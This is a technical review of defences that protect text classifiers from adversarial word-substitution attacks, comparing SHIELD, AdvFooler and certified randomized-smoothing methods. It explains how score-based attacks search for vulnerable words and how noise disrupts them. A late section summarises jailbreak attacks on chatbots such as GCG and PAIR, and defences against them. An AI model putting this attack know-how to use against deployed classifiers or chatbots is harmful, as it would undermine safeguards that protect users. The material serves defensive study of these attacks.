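Le and colleagues report weighted F1 scores on unaltered texts. A label's F1 score combines the share of texts given that label that really have it with the share of texts really having it that the model finds. The weighted version averages the scores of all labels in proportion to how common each label is. On average, SHIELD kept F1 close to the base model's. The clearest loss was a slight drop for the RNN on hate speech.

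Le and colleagues report F1 for clean texts, which is reasonable for tasks where one label is much more common than another. But they report accuracy for attacked texts, and subtracting accuracy from F1 does not give the damage that an attack did. Readers also can't calculate the exact attack success rate, because that requires the clean accuracy.

On BERT, SHIELD adds 8.3% to the number of parameters. For BERT-base, which has 110 million, that is about 9 million more. Nearly all of these are in the prediction heads, since the gate has only a few thousand. An ensemble of five BERT-base models would add 440 million.

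Parameter counts are a poor guide to how much computation training takes, because the gradient loss also requires backward passes through the frozen layers. Le and colleagues claim that SHIELD avoids the heavy computation of retraining a large model, which is plausible, but they give no training times to support it. The only figure for running the finished classifier comes from Gupta and colleagues, who measured an average of 22 milliseconds per text over 200 texts. They did not give a time for undefended BERT, so the delay that SHIELD adds is unknown.

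Le and colleagues also varied the number of queries an attacker could make against RoBERTa. Allowing more queries lowered accuracy both with and without SHIELD, but accuracy fell more slowly with SHIELD, especially under greedy attacks. Limiting how many texts a customer may submit would therefore add some protection. Genetic and swarm attacks need thousands of queries per text, so a strict limit might well be enough to stop them without changing the model.

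### Tuning and the choice of model

Le and colleagues chose SHIELD's temperature by testing candidate values against TextFooler and DeepWordBug on a separate set of texts, so neither attack was unseen. This most weakens the comparison with the six other defences, because two of its three attacks were TextFooler and DeepWordBug. The third, PWWS, was new but closely resembles TextFooler.

The tuning is less of a concern for the main results, because 12 of the 14 attacks played no part in it, and those 12 account for 144 of the 168 comparisons. Using two attacks to choose one number also prepares the defense much less than training the whole model on attacked texts would. Such widespread gains are hard to explain by tuning alone. Tuning more plausibly enlarged the most striking individual results, such as RoBERTa's under TextFooler.

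Le and colleagues also report the best single model rather than the average of several training runs. Runs of the same procedure start from different random weights and produce different classifiers, and the best of several will usually do better than the next one an owner trains. Suppose that accuracy under attack varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of five runs would then be expected to score about 3.5 points above the average. That difference is too small to explain a gain of 43 points, but it could turn several of the small losses among the 168 comparisons into ties or gains. Without knowing the spread between runs, a reader can't tell which of the smaller gains would recur.

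SHIELD's randomness adds a second source of variation, so some attacks recorded as successes would fail if the attacker submitted the same altered text again. In that respect, the published figures may understate the protection. This matters less against a spammer, who needs a message to get through only once, than against someone whose post must pass repeated checks to stay up.

The claims have also narrowed over time. When Le and colleagues posted the first version in November 2020, they called the method SIENA and claimed gains against white-box attacks as well. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can calculate which change would do the most harm. In the March 2022 version, they claim protection only against black-box attacks. SHIELD should be judged by the narrower claim, because an attacker who has the weights can also switch off the noise in a private copy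 of the model, and a defence that depends on random scores offers little protection against that.

### An independent test on BERT

In 2023, Gupta and colleagues compared SHIELD with ATINTER, their own method, which rewrites texts before classification. They applied SHIELD to BERT-base on four datasets. SST-2 and MR contain sentences from film reviews, AGNews contains news items sorted by topic, and MNLI contains pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The five attacks were TextFooler, TextBugger, BAE, PWWS and DeepWordBug.

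The next table shows the SHIELD paper's results, averaged over the five attacks. The third column is the paper's own measure, the share of correctly classified texts that withstand the attack. The last column multiplies that share by clean accuracy, which gives accuracy under attack as Le and colleagues define it. In each cell, the first number is for plain BERT and the second is for BERT with SHIELD.

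| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Withstand the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4% → 88.8% | 20.4% → 16.7% | 18.8% → 14.8% |
| MR | 84.2% → 82.1% | 25.5% → 19.7% | 21.5% → 16.2% |
| MNLI | 83.5% → 79.5% | 6.2% → 8.4% | 5.2% → 6.6% |
| AGNews | 94.9% → 92.4% | 46.6% → 47.6% | 44.2% → 44.0% |

SHIELD made BERT easier to attack on both sets of film reviews. (Gupta and colleagues report a loss of 5.1 points on MR in their summary, but their figures for individual attacks average 5.7.) The small gain on AGNews disappears after adjusting for the lower clean accuracy. Only MNLI shows a gain on both measures, and attacks on it still succeed more than 90% of the time. The relative gains on MNLI are 34% on the first measure and 28% on the second, well within the range that Le and colleagues claim.

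The results for individual attacks are less bleak. Resistance to TextFooler rose on all four datasets, though only by 1.4 to 1.9 points. The losses were mainly against BAE and TextBugger. On MR, for instance, the share of texts that withstood TextBugger dropped from 37.3% to 22.3%, and the share that withstood BAE from 38.4% to 27.4%. SHIELD did better in 12 of 20 comparisons and worse in eight. Le and colleagues had found falls in 14 of 168.

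SHIELD did not consistently increase the number of queries an attack needed. TextFooler needed more queries on MNLI and AGNews, but on MR its average fell from 117.7 to 98.7. The noise may sometimes have produced a wrong label by itself, causing the attack software to stop early, or the patched model may have been easier to fool. Query counts alone are not enough to tell which.

The temperature probably explains part of the disagreement between the two groups. Gupta and colleagues found SHIELD "very sensitive" to it, with a strong trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. They tried four values from 1.0 to 0.001 and reported the model that kept the most clean accuracy, while Le and colleagues chose the value that gave the most robustness. An owner who values robustness over clean accuracy could therefore expect better protection than Gupta and colleagues measured.

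That owner would lose some accuracy on clean texts, though, since even the most accurate of the four settings lowered BERT's by between 2.1 and 4.0 points. If the trade-off is as strong as Gupta and colleagues describe, a more robust setting would have lowered it further. These losses are hard to reconcile with Le and colleagues' finding that SHIELD leaves performance on clean texts almost unchanged. The two groups used different tasks, apart from film reviews, and reported different scores, but neither difference obviously explains the gap.

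Each group also had its own method to promote. Researchers tend to work harder on their own method than on a competitor's, which could have inflated SHIELD's results in the experiments by Le and colleagues and depressed them in those by Gupta and colleagues. The ATINTER experiments show no sign that SHIELD in particular was treated carelessly. SHIELD was not the best-performing rival there, but adversarial training, which Le and colleagues had found to be the strongest alternative on BERT, did little better than SHIELD and also lowered average resistance on both sets of film reviews.

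The sensitivity to temperature is also relevant to the doubt about how SHIELD's software adds noise. Under the published formula, one head takes almost all the weight at a temperature of 0.1 unless the top two are nearly level, so lowering the temperature to 0.001 should change a trained model's answers very little. If the program instead divides by the temperature before adding the noise, a lower temperature also removes randomness, and a strong trade-off would be unsurprising. Training at different temperatures could also produce different heads, which would make the results vary under either version. Settling the question would require training SHIELD several times at each temperature on the same data and reporting clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, and how often the label of an unchanged text flips.

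## AdvFooler: adding random noise inside an unchanged model

AdvFooler makes a classifier's scores vary randomly without training any part of it. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) add small random numbers to the model's internal representation of a text on every query. The owner keeps all the trained weights, including the prediction head that SHIELD would replace, and changes only the code that runs the model. Like SHIELD, AdvFooler requires access to the model's internals.

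The idea came from image classification, where *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) describes adding random noise to each submitted image. A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can, but the network turns words into vectors, which noise can shift by arbitrarily small amounts. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues study noise on the internal representations of image classifiers in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023). Three of them also worked on AdvFooler.

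### How the noise enters the model

BERT-base passes a text through 12 layers. Each layer receives a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) and hands new vectors to the next. AdvFooler adds fresh noise to the input of each layer:

$$z_l = h_l(z_{l-1} + \varepsilon_l), \qquad \varepsilon_l \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \nu I)$$

Here *h_l* is layer *l*, *z_{l−1}* is the output of the layer before it, and *ε_l* contains a separate Gaussian (bell-curve) draw for every number in the vectors, with mean zero and variance *ν* (standard deviation √*ν*). After the last layer, the usual prediction head computes the scores.

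The owner chooses *ν* by running the model on a small set of clean, labelled texts and raising the noise until accuracy falls by an acceptable amount. Hoang and colleagues accepted a fall of 1%. Unlike the tuning of SHIELD's temperature, this procedure uses no attacked texts.

Hoang and colleagues assume that small noise leaves the model's average scores unchanged. If so, a text that fools the base model also fools the defended model on average. AdvFooler then protects the model by making adversarial examples harder to find, not by removing any of them.

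### How far the noise spreads the importance scores

Suppose the program adds noise *v* at one place in the model. Write *h* for everything before that place and *g* for everything after it, so that the score for the correct label is *g_y(h(x))*. For small noise, the score changes roughly in a straight line:

$$g_y(h(x) + v) \approx g_y(h(x)) + \nabla g_y(h(x)) \cdot v$$

The last term is a sum of independent Gaussian draws, each multiplied by one component of the gradient. Multiplying a draw by *a* multiplies its variance by *a*², so the whole term has variance *ν*‖∇*g_y*(*h*(*x*))‖². An importance score is the difference between two queries with separate noise, and the variances add:

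$$I_w^{\text{new}} \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(I_w,\; \nu\big(\|\nabla g_y(h(x))\|^2 + \|\nabla g_y(h(x_{\setminus w}))\|^2\big)\Big)$$

Hoang and colleagues omit the squares from this result in Theorem 3.1 and at the end of its proof in the appendix. The squares follow from the proof's linear approximation, and Nguyen and colleagues include them in the corresponding expression for images. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4), with length 5, and *ν* is 0.01, the variance is 9 × 0.01 + 16 × 0.01 = 0.25, which equals 0.01 × 5². The version without squares wrongly gives 0.05.

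The theorem's main conclusion still holds after the correction, because more noise still spreads the importance scores further. But the protection depends on the text more strongly than the printed formula implies. If the gradients double in length, the standard deviation of the noise in the importance score also doubles, whereas the printed formula gives an increase of only 41%. With independent noise at several layers, each layer adds its own variance, so the total spread is larger for the same *ν*.

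### When the attacker picks the wrong word

Suppose that deleting one word lowers the score by 0.05 more than deleting another, and that the noise in each shortened text's score is independent with a standard deviation of 0.04. The attacker subtracts both scores from the same score for the original text, so any noise in that one cancels out of the comparison. The noise in the difference has a standard deviation of

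$$\sqrt{0.04^2 + 0.04^2} \approx 0.057$$

The attacker gets the order wrong when this noise exceeds the true difference of 0.05 (0.88 standard deviations) in the opposite direction, which happens about 19% of the time. The next table gives the same calculation for other differences.

| True difference in importance | Chance of ranking the two words wrongly |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 36% |
| 0.05 | 19% |
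| 0.10 | 4% |
| 0.17 | 0.1% |

The last row gives the difference between "delicious" and "friendly" in the invented restaurant review. Noise of this size would almost never change their order, so the attacker would still start with "delicious".

Noise is more likely to change which word ranks as most important in a longer text. A word that leads a single rival by 0.10 ranks first 96% of the time. With the same lead over 40 equally unimportant words, it ranks first only about 62% of the time, and with 200 such words, about 41%, because the noise is likely to raise at least one of them above it. In a news text that Hoang and colleagues examined, "Airlines" was the most important word for the base model, but "Yesterday" took its place once they added noise.

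A wrong word ranking alone might not stop an attack, since Yoo and colleagues found that changing words in random order was about as effective with some sets of synonyms. But AdvFooler's noise also affects the choice of replacements, because the attacker tests them on the same model. The attacker may keep a synonym that only seemed to help because of the noise, which wastes one of the limited number of words they can change.

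### Results against other defences

Hoang and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa on AG News (news items in four categories) and IMDB (film reviews). They attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test texts with TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. The attacker could change at most 30% of the words in a news item and 10% in a film review, and could make at most 50 queries for each token in the text.

An ordinary greedy attack rarely needs more queries than the cap allows, since it ranks each word once and then tries up to 50 replacements for it. The cap would hinder an attacker much more if they repeated each query to average out the noise. Hoang and colleagues examine this case only in a brief additional experiment.

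The table gives accuracy under TextFooler. TMD moves each text's representation closer to those of ordinary texts, while SAFER and RanMASK classify many altered copies of a text and take a vote. All three require training.

| Model and dataset | No defence | AdvFooler | TMD | SAFER | RanMASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 36.8% | 50.1% | 51.6% | 46.7% | 54.6% |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 41.0% | 53.3% | 55.2% | 50.3% | 54.2% |
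| BERT, IMDB | 11.9% | 49.1% | 45.1% | 50.5% | 35.8% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 11.4% | 63.7% | 66.4% | 63.6% | 54.1% |

AdvFooler added 12 to 13 points on AG News, and 37 and 52 points on IMDB. IMDB's longer reviews may explain part of the difference, because they contain more unimportant words that noise can push up the ranking. The stricter limit on changed words probably also helped, since an attacker who wastes changes runs out of them sooner.

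The full comparison covers seven defences, including three that change how the model is trained: ASCC, FreeLB and InfoBERT. Across the 12 combinations of model, dataset and attack, AdvFooler never came first; it came second in five, third in six and fourth in one. Many of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. AdvFooler's advantage is that it stays close to the best method on both datasets. RanMASK did best on AG News with BERT but fell well behind on IMDB, and SAFER did well on IMDB but less well on AG News.

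RanMASK also lowers clean accuracy on AG News to about 90%. When Hoang and colleagues retrained it with less masking, BERT's clean accuracy rose to 93.5%, but its accuracy under TextFooler fell from 54.6% to 24.1%, which is worse than BERT with no defence. AdvFooler is therefore the better choice on this dataset for an owner who can't give up 4 points of clean accuracy.

AdvFooler also increases the number of queries an attack needs. On AG News, TextFooler averaged 701 queries per text against the defended BERT and 317 against the plain model. Ranking the words takes the same number of queries in both cases, so the extra queries went into trying replacements. Some of the increase arises because more attacks fail, and a failed attack tries more words before it stops. But on IMDB with RoBERTa, where AdvFooler and SAFER left almost the same share of texts correctly classified, TextFooler used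 3,255 queries against AdvFooler and 1,875 against SAFER.

### The cost in clean accuracy

The published loss of clean accuracy for BERT on AG News is wrong. The paper's 2024 revision lists an accuracy of 95.14% for the plain model and 93.67% with AdvFooler, a fall of 1.47 points, but the same table lists the fall as 0.53. The first version listed 94.20% for the plain model, which gives a fall of 0.53, so Hoang and colleagues seem to have updated the accuracy without updating the difference.

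The 94.20% appears to be plain BERT's accuracy on the 1,000 texts used in the attacks. TextFooler left 36.8% of those texts correctly classified and had a success rate of 60.93%, so plain BERT must have classified 36.8 / (1 − 0.6093) = 94.2% of them correctly before the attack. The printed loss of 0.53 is therefore probably the difference between plain BERT's accuracy on those texts and the defended BERT's accuracy on the full test set. When both are measured on the full set, the loss exceeds the 1% limit that Hoang and colleagues set. In the other three combinations of model and dataset, the loss ranges from 0.24 to 0.84 points.

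AdvFooler's scores also remain usable as measures of confidence. Hoang and colleagues checked this because a defender could defeat every score-based attack by returning the same meaningless number each time. They measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. With AdvFooler, BERT's calibration error fell from 3.9% to 2.3% on AG News and rose from 6.3% to 6.9% on IMDB. A service whose customers sort comments by score could probably tolerate these changes, although two comments with similar scores might swap places from one query to the next.

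### Paraphrases and label-only attacks

Hoang and colleagues also tested AdvFooler against MAYA, an attack that makes larger changes than the three main ones by paraphrasing phrases and whole sentences as well as replacing words. MAYA cut BERT's accuracy on AG News to 4.8%. AdvFooler raised it to 21.0%, and only TMD did better, with 28.0%.

MAYA chooses among paraphrases by comparing confidence scores, so noise can mislead it. The result is weaker evidence about SCPNA, a template attack that can work without such comparisons. Even against AdvFooler, MAYA succeeds on 77.5% of the texts that the model classified correctly before the attack.

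Hoang and colleagues also report that AdvFooler remains effective against an attack that sees only labels, not scores. Nguyen and colleagues explain, for images, how noise inside the model can disrupt such an attack. The attacker looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and so submits many inputs close to the boundary between two labels. Near that boundary, the small change in scores caused by the noise can flip the label, and the attacker may then reject a useful change or accept a useless one.

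A flipped label can also make a failed attack look successful, as with SHIELD. Nguyen and colleagues therefore count an attack on a random model as successful only if the model's average output for the altered input is wrong. That standard is too lenient on the defense for a spam filter, because a spam message only has to be misclassified once to get through.

### Combining noise with adversarial training

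AdvFooler can run on top of a model that already has another defence. Hoang and colleagues tried this with FreeLB, which trains the model on small worst-case shifts of its word vectors, and with InfoBERT, which uses information theory during training to make the model's features more robust.

| BERT under TextBugger | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 35.2% | 9.2% |
| AdvFooler alone | 50.1% | 42.4% |
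| FreeLB alone | 47.3% | 25.8% |
| FreeLB with AdvFooler | 62.5% | 49.6% |
| InfoBERT alone | 45.2% | 22.5% |
| InfoBERT with AdvFooler | 64.3% | 46.6% |

On AG News, AdvFooler alone gains 14.9 points, FreeLB alone gains 12.1, and the two together gain 27.3, almost exactly the sum. This is consistent with FreeLB reducing how many alterations fool the model and AdvFooler making the remaining ones harder to find. On IMDB, the combination gains 40.4 points, less than the sum of 49.8, so their effects partly overlap there.

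The combinations are also more robust on AG News than any of the seven defences alone, under all three attacks. Adding AdvFooler to FreeLB lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point. An owner whose model is already adversarially trained therefore has good reason to add the noise, at least against attackers who don't repeat their queries.

### Where to add the noise, and how much

Hoang and colleagues tried adding noise in five places and got the best results by adding it after each layer's attention step, in which the tokens exchange information. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, they added it only to a special token that the model places at the start of each text and uses for the final classification. The main results therefore come from a different setup than the general description of AdvFooler, which suggests adding noise to every layer's whole input.

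This choice made a large difference on IMDB. BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 49.1% with noise on the special token after attention, 30.2% with noise on all tokens after attention, and 25.6% with noise on the special token before attention. On AG News, the first two options differed by only 1.5 points, but the third again did much worse.

For every combination, the main tables report results for the noise location that gave the highest average accuracy under the three attacks. A model's owner can choose the amount of noise using only clean texts, but would have to run attacks to choose the location this way. The published scores are therefore somewhat optimistic for someone who adds AdvFooler to a new model without testing several locations. Even the worst of the five locations more than doubled BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB, but it added only about 2 points on AG News.

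In a separate test on AG News, noise in an early layer protected the model better than noise in a middle or late layer, and noise in all layers worked best. Raising *ν* initially increased accuracy under attack with little effect on clean accuracy, but beyond a certain point both declined. Accuracy under attack declined too because a very noisy model misclassifies some texts even without an attack, and those texts still count as errors.

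Adding Gaussian noise inside the model also has a practical advantage over changing words at random, because the owner can make the noise as small as necessary. Hiding a word changes the input in one large step, which makes a classifier unreliable if it hasn't been trained for it. When Hoang and colleagues applied RanMASK's random masking to an ordinary BERT and took a single answer per query, accuracy under attack on AG News fell to 0%.

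### Later changes inside frozen language models

Researchers have since applied similar changes to larger language models for other purposes. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to the vectors of a user's words to counter jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot answer requests it should refuse. The method, RESTA, makes ten noisy copies of the prompt's vectors and uses them to choose each of the first 20 tokens of the answer by majority vote. It then generates the rest of the answer from the original prompt, without noise. The version in the main results stretches or shrinks each word's vector but keeps it on the same line, in the hope of preserving the word's meaning.

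On the chatbot Vicuna-13B, RESTA reduced the success rate of GCG, an attack that appends a computed string of text to the prompt, from 94% to 2%. The same amount of noise reduced the success rate of PAIR, in which a second language model writes the jailbreak, from 84.1% to 30.4%. It also lowered the chatbot's score on an instruction-following test from 47% to 27.5%. Reducing the noise by at least half made this drop much smaller, but half of the PAIR prompts then succeeded.

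RESTA's results can't show how AdvFooler would perform on a large model. Hase and colleagues tested RESTA with ready-made attack prompts, so the attacker never had to search against the noisy model. RESTA's noise disrupts a finished attack, and its vote removes much of the randomness that AdvFooler relies on to mislead an attacker's search.

In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) instead alter an image classifier's returned scores without randomness. The altered scores point the attacker in a misleading direction but keep the top label the same. Repeating a query gives the same answer, so there is no noise to average away. They tested the method only on images.

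In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) question the assumption, shared by AdvFooler, that random disturbances leave a model's average output unchanged. This holds when the output responds linearly, but neural networks are nonlinear. To second order, noise of variance *ν* shifts the average score by *ν*/2 times the sum of the score's second derivatives. Zhou and colleagues found such shifts in many internal features of large language models when they introduced random typing errors or changed a prompt's format.

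Zhou and colleagues correct the affected output by subtracting a constant, without retraining the whole model. Suppose a model assigns texts scoring below zero to one category and those scoring above zero to another, and two texts score −2 and 2. If typing errors move their average scores to 0.5 and 4.5, subtracting 2.5 restores the original scores and labels. If the errors instead move them to −0.5 and 0.5, both texts are closer to the boundary, and no constant can move both away from it. Zhou and colleagues observed both kinds of case in experiments with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They claim protection only against random changes, and an attacker could still compare the corrected model's scores from one query to the next.

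## Voting over randomly altered copies of the input

AdvFooler leaves its noise in the scores, where it misleads the attacker. Randomized smoothing also adds noise, but averages most of it out. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs the classifier on each and returns the label that wins the vote. If two texts differ in only a few words, many of their altered copies are identical, so the two votes can't differ by much. This makes it possible to prove, for a given text, that no change within a stated limit can alter the label, and such a proof is called a certificate.

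Methods differ in how they alter the copies. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, replace words with random synonyms. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, replace random words with a mask symbol, a method they call RanMASK. Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, classify random samples of a text's words or sentences. Their method, Sample Shielding, has no certificate.

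### How a vote becomes a certificate

Suppose a review has 20 words, each copy masks 16 of them at random, and an attacker changes one word. In 80% of copies the mask covers that word, so the classifier receives the same input as it would have from the original review. The changed word is visible in the other 20%, and at worst the classifier changes its label on all of those copies. If it labeled more than 70% of the original review's copies "positive", it still labels more than 50% of the altered review's copies "positive". With two labels, the majority vote therefore stays "positive" whatever the new word is.

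For a text of *h* words with *k* left visible, the share of copies that show at least one of *d* changed words is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}$$

The certificate holds if the correct label's vote share, minus Δ, is still above one half. For the 20-word review with four visible words, this gives:

| Words changed | Copies showing a changed word | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
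| 1 | 20% | above 70% |
| 2 | 37% | above 87% |
| 3 | 51% | impossible |

Masking 18 words instead of 16 would allow a certificate for up to five changed words, but the classifier would have to label each copy from the two words left. Masking half the words or fewer can't certify even one change.

The program also has to estimate the vote share, because longer texts have too many possible copies to try. A 43-word news item with eight visible words has about 145 million. Zeng and colleagues count the votes in a random sample and calculate a lower limit for the share that holds with 95% confidence. If 720 of 1,000 copies are classified as positive, the lower limit is about 69.6%, which is too low to certify one change in the 20-word review. With 3,600 of 5,000 copies, the share is the same but the lower limit is about 70.9%, which is enough. Zeng and colleagues use 5,000 copies to certify.

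The certificate applies to the vote over all possible copies, but a working service votes over only a sample. If an attack reduces the correct label's true share to 51%, the certificate still holds, but a vote over 100 copies gives the wrong label nearly 40% of the time.

### Two problems with RanMASK's published limits

Zeng and colleagues relax the requirement by multiplying Δ by a number *β*. Among the copies of the original text that show the words to be changed, *β* is the share with the correct label. This is sound because changing a copy that was already mislabeled can't remove a correct vote. However, *β* depends on which words the attacker picks. Zeng and colleagues use the overall vote share instead because they found that the two are close when averaged over randomly chosen words, but an attacker does not choose words at random.

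Suppose the 20-word review depends heavily on "delicious". All the copies that show the word are classified as positive, as are 56.25% of the others, so 65% of all copies are positive. Setting *β* to 0.65 gives 0.65 − 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.52, and the program issues a certificate. But if the attacker replaces "delicious" with a word that turns every copy that shows it negative, the positive share falls to 45% and the label changes. Setting *β* to 1 avoids this false certificate but requires a larger majority.

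The published limits also appear to be one word too high. Zeng and colleagues report that RanMASK, masking 90% of words, certifies more than half of AG News texts against any change to five words. Their procedure raises the number of changed words until the certification condition fails, then returns the number at which it failed. They report a limit of one word at a masking rate of 40%, but at that rate a changed word is visible in about 60% of copies and could overturn a unanimous vote.

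An independent test fits this explanation. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) ran RanMASK on AG News and found median limits of two words at 80% masking and four at 90%, each one word lower than Zeng and colleagues reported. The headline limit for AG News is therefore probably four words. For the short film-review sentences of SST-2, it is probably one word instead of the published two.

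### Certificates for listed synonyms

SAFER's certificate covers attacks that change every word, but only to synonyms on a fixed list. Ye and colleagues group words by linking those with very similar vectors and following chains of links. Suppose "delicious", "tasty" and "flavoursome" form one complete group. Each copy then contains one of the three at random, whichever one the attacker wrote, so the attacker's choice among them has no effect on the vote.

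In a group of more than 100 words, each word's replacements come only from its 100 nearest, so two synonyms may have different replacement sets, and the certificate has to allow for the difference. If the attacker replaces two words, and each new word shares 90% of its set with the word it replaced, up to 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the vote can move from the correct label to its rival, so the correct label needs a lead of more than 38 points. With two labels, Ye and colleagues add a margin of 4.6 points for sampling error, based on 5,000 copies and 99% confidence.

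Larger replacement sets make certificates easier to obtain but can damage the text. With sets of up to 20 words, a CNN had a clean accuracy of 88.5% on IMDB film reviews, and SAFER certified that 65.6% of all reviews would be labelled correctly whichever listed synonyms the attacker used. Sets of up to 100 words raised this certified accuracy to 81.2% and barely changed clean accuracy. With sets of up to 1,000, clean accuracy fell to 67.5% and certified accuracy to 65.1%, probably because long chains of synonyms lead to words with quite different meanings.

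BERT did best on IMDB, with a certified accuracy of 87.35%. On Amazon reviews, which have five labels, SAFER reached only 24.9% with a CNN.

Zeng and colleagues object that a defender can't know which synonyms an attacker will use. BERT-Attack generates replacements from the context, and a deliberate misspelling is unlikely to be on any synonym list. SAFER therefore gives a very strong guarantee, but only against substitutions from its synonym list.

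### Certificates for insertions and deletions

RanMASK's certificate covers any replacement word, including a misspelling, but only if the text keeps the same number of words. It no longer applies if an attacker inserts even one word, because masked copies of two texts with different lengths never match. TextBugger can increase the word count by putting a space inside a word.

Huang and colleagues delete words instead of masking them. If the attacker inserts a word and the program deletes it, the copy contains no trace of the insertion. Their certificate, CERT-ED, covers any mixture of inserted, deleted and replaced words up to a total of *r* edits, so a space inside a word counts as two edits, a replacement and an insertion. When the program deletes each word with probability *p*, the limit is

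$$r = \left\lfloor \log_p \frac{2 + \mu' - \mu}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Here *μ* is a lower limit on the leading label's vote share and *μ′* an upper limit on the runner-up's. With two labels, the leading label's share must exceed 1.5 − *p^r*. For three edits at a deletion rate of 90%, that is 1.5 − 0.9³, or 77.1%. The formula doesn't depend on the text's length, so at this deletion rate it can certify at most six edits in any text.

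The table shows results for RoBERTa. In each dataset, at least half of the texts have a certificate at least as large as the value in the last column.

| Dataset | Average words | Deletion rate | Clean accuracy | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 94.8% → 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.5% → 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam email | 228 | 90% | 98.0% → 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% → 98.3% | 6 |
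| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% → 92.1% | 8 |

In the same tests, RanMASK certified seven replacements on SatNews and matched CERT-ED's limits on the other four datasets. For the same limit, CERT-ED's certificates are stronger because they also cover insertions and deletions.

The limit is much lower for IMDB reviews than for spam emails, which are equally long. A few words can determine a review's sentiment, so copies that lose them get different labels. For some reviews a high limit wouldn't be desirable, because the certificate also covers edits that reverse the meaning, such as replacing "delicious" with "disgusting". Changing two words seldom turns a spam email into a legitimate one, so for spam the certificate guarantees behaviour that the owner wants.

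Even eight edits change only 2% of an average SatNews article. Paraphrasing one long sentence can change more than that, so none of these certificates gives useful protection against sentence-level attacks such as SCPNA.

*Text-CRS* (2023) uses separate smoothing methods for replacing, reordering, inserting and deleting words. Huang and colleagues argue that its certificates cover only part of the possible edits of a given size, so its guaranteed limit under their definition is zero for any text longer than two words. That objection is fair if an attacker can mix edits freely, but the certificates still have some value against an attacker restricted to the changes they cover.

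A fixed deletion rate also suits some texts better than others. Deleting 90% of words leaves about 23 words of an average IMDB review but only four of an average AG News item. *AdaptDel* (2025) keeps the deletion method and the edit-distance certificate but adapts the rate to the input.

### Which methods need retraining

The certificates are valid for any base model, because the proofs depend only on how many copies of two texts match. But a classifier that hasn't trained on masked texts labels them unreliably, so its labels disagree across copies. The lower vote share reduces both clean accuracy and the number of changes the vote can certify.

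Zeng and colleagues train RanMASK's base model on masked texts, and Huang and colleagues fine-tune theirs on texts with deleted words. Ye and colleagues train SAFER's base model on texts with random synonyms, but with BERT they adjust only the top layer, so SAFER then changes about as much of the model as SHIELD does. Sample Shielding uses the classifier unchanged.

In *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also tried RanMASK on the large language model Alpaca without fine-tuning. The next table compares these untrained uses with trained ones.

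| Model and method | Words masked or removed | Trained on altered texts | Dataset | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Sample Shielding | 70% | no | AG News | 99.6% → 94.5% |
| RoBERTa, RanMASK | 80% | yes | AG News | 94.8% → 93.9% |
| BERT, Sample Shielding | 70% | no | IMDB | 91.3% → 86.8% |
| RoBERTa, RanMASK | 80% | yes | IMDB | 93.5% → 90.2% |
| Alpaca, RanMASK | tuned per dataset | no | SST-2 | 89.0% → 84.0% |
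| RoBERTa, RanMASK | 30% | yes | SST-2 | 94.3% → 92.7% |

The untrained classifiers lost 4.5 to 5.1 points, and the trained ones lost 0.9 to 3.3. Because the models differ, something other than training could explain the gap. BERT's 99.6% on AG News is also suspiciously high. If its training data included some of the test texts, part of the drop may come from losing memorised answers.

Without training, the loss of accuracy depends on how the program samples the text. When Rusert and Srinivasan sampled whole sentences instead of single words, BERT's accuracy on IMDB did not fall. But sentence sampling did badly on AG News, where the texts are short and the attacked words are harder to avoid. BERT correctly classified only 29.6% of the texts altered by TextFooler with sentence sampling, compared with 75.5% with word sampling.

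### Language models that fill in their own masks

A large language model can repair the masked copies itself. SelfDenoise, a method by Zhang and colleagues, masks random words and prompts the model, with a few examples, to fill the gaps. If too few words remain for a sensible guess, it removes the masks instead. It then asks the same model to classify each resulting text and takes a vote. The owner needs no access to the model's weights, but each copy may need a second call to the model.

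On AG News, SelfDenoise lowered Alpaca's clean accuracy from 85% to 84%. Under DeepWordBug, it raised accuracy from 58.5% to 70%, while accuracy with RanMASK without fine-tuning was 58%. Under TextBugger, accuracy was 50.5% with no defence, 53% with RanMASK and 66% with SelfDenoise. The attacker could change at most 10% of the words. Zhang and colleagues report SelfDenoise's gain under DeepWordBug as 19.7%, which is a relative increase; the absolute increase is 11.5 percentage points.

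Zhang and colleagues also report that, for changes to 5% of words, SelfDenoise's certified accuracy was 11.5% higher than RanMASK's on SST-2 and 26.3% higher on AG News. They follow RanMASK's certification procedure, so these results may share its two problems. A follow-up, *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024), used the method to defend against jailbreaks, including attacks aimed directly at the smoothed model. The defence stopped more attacks as masking increased.

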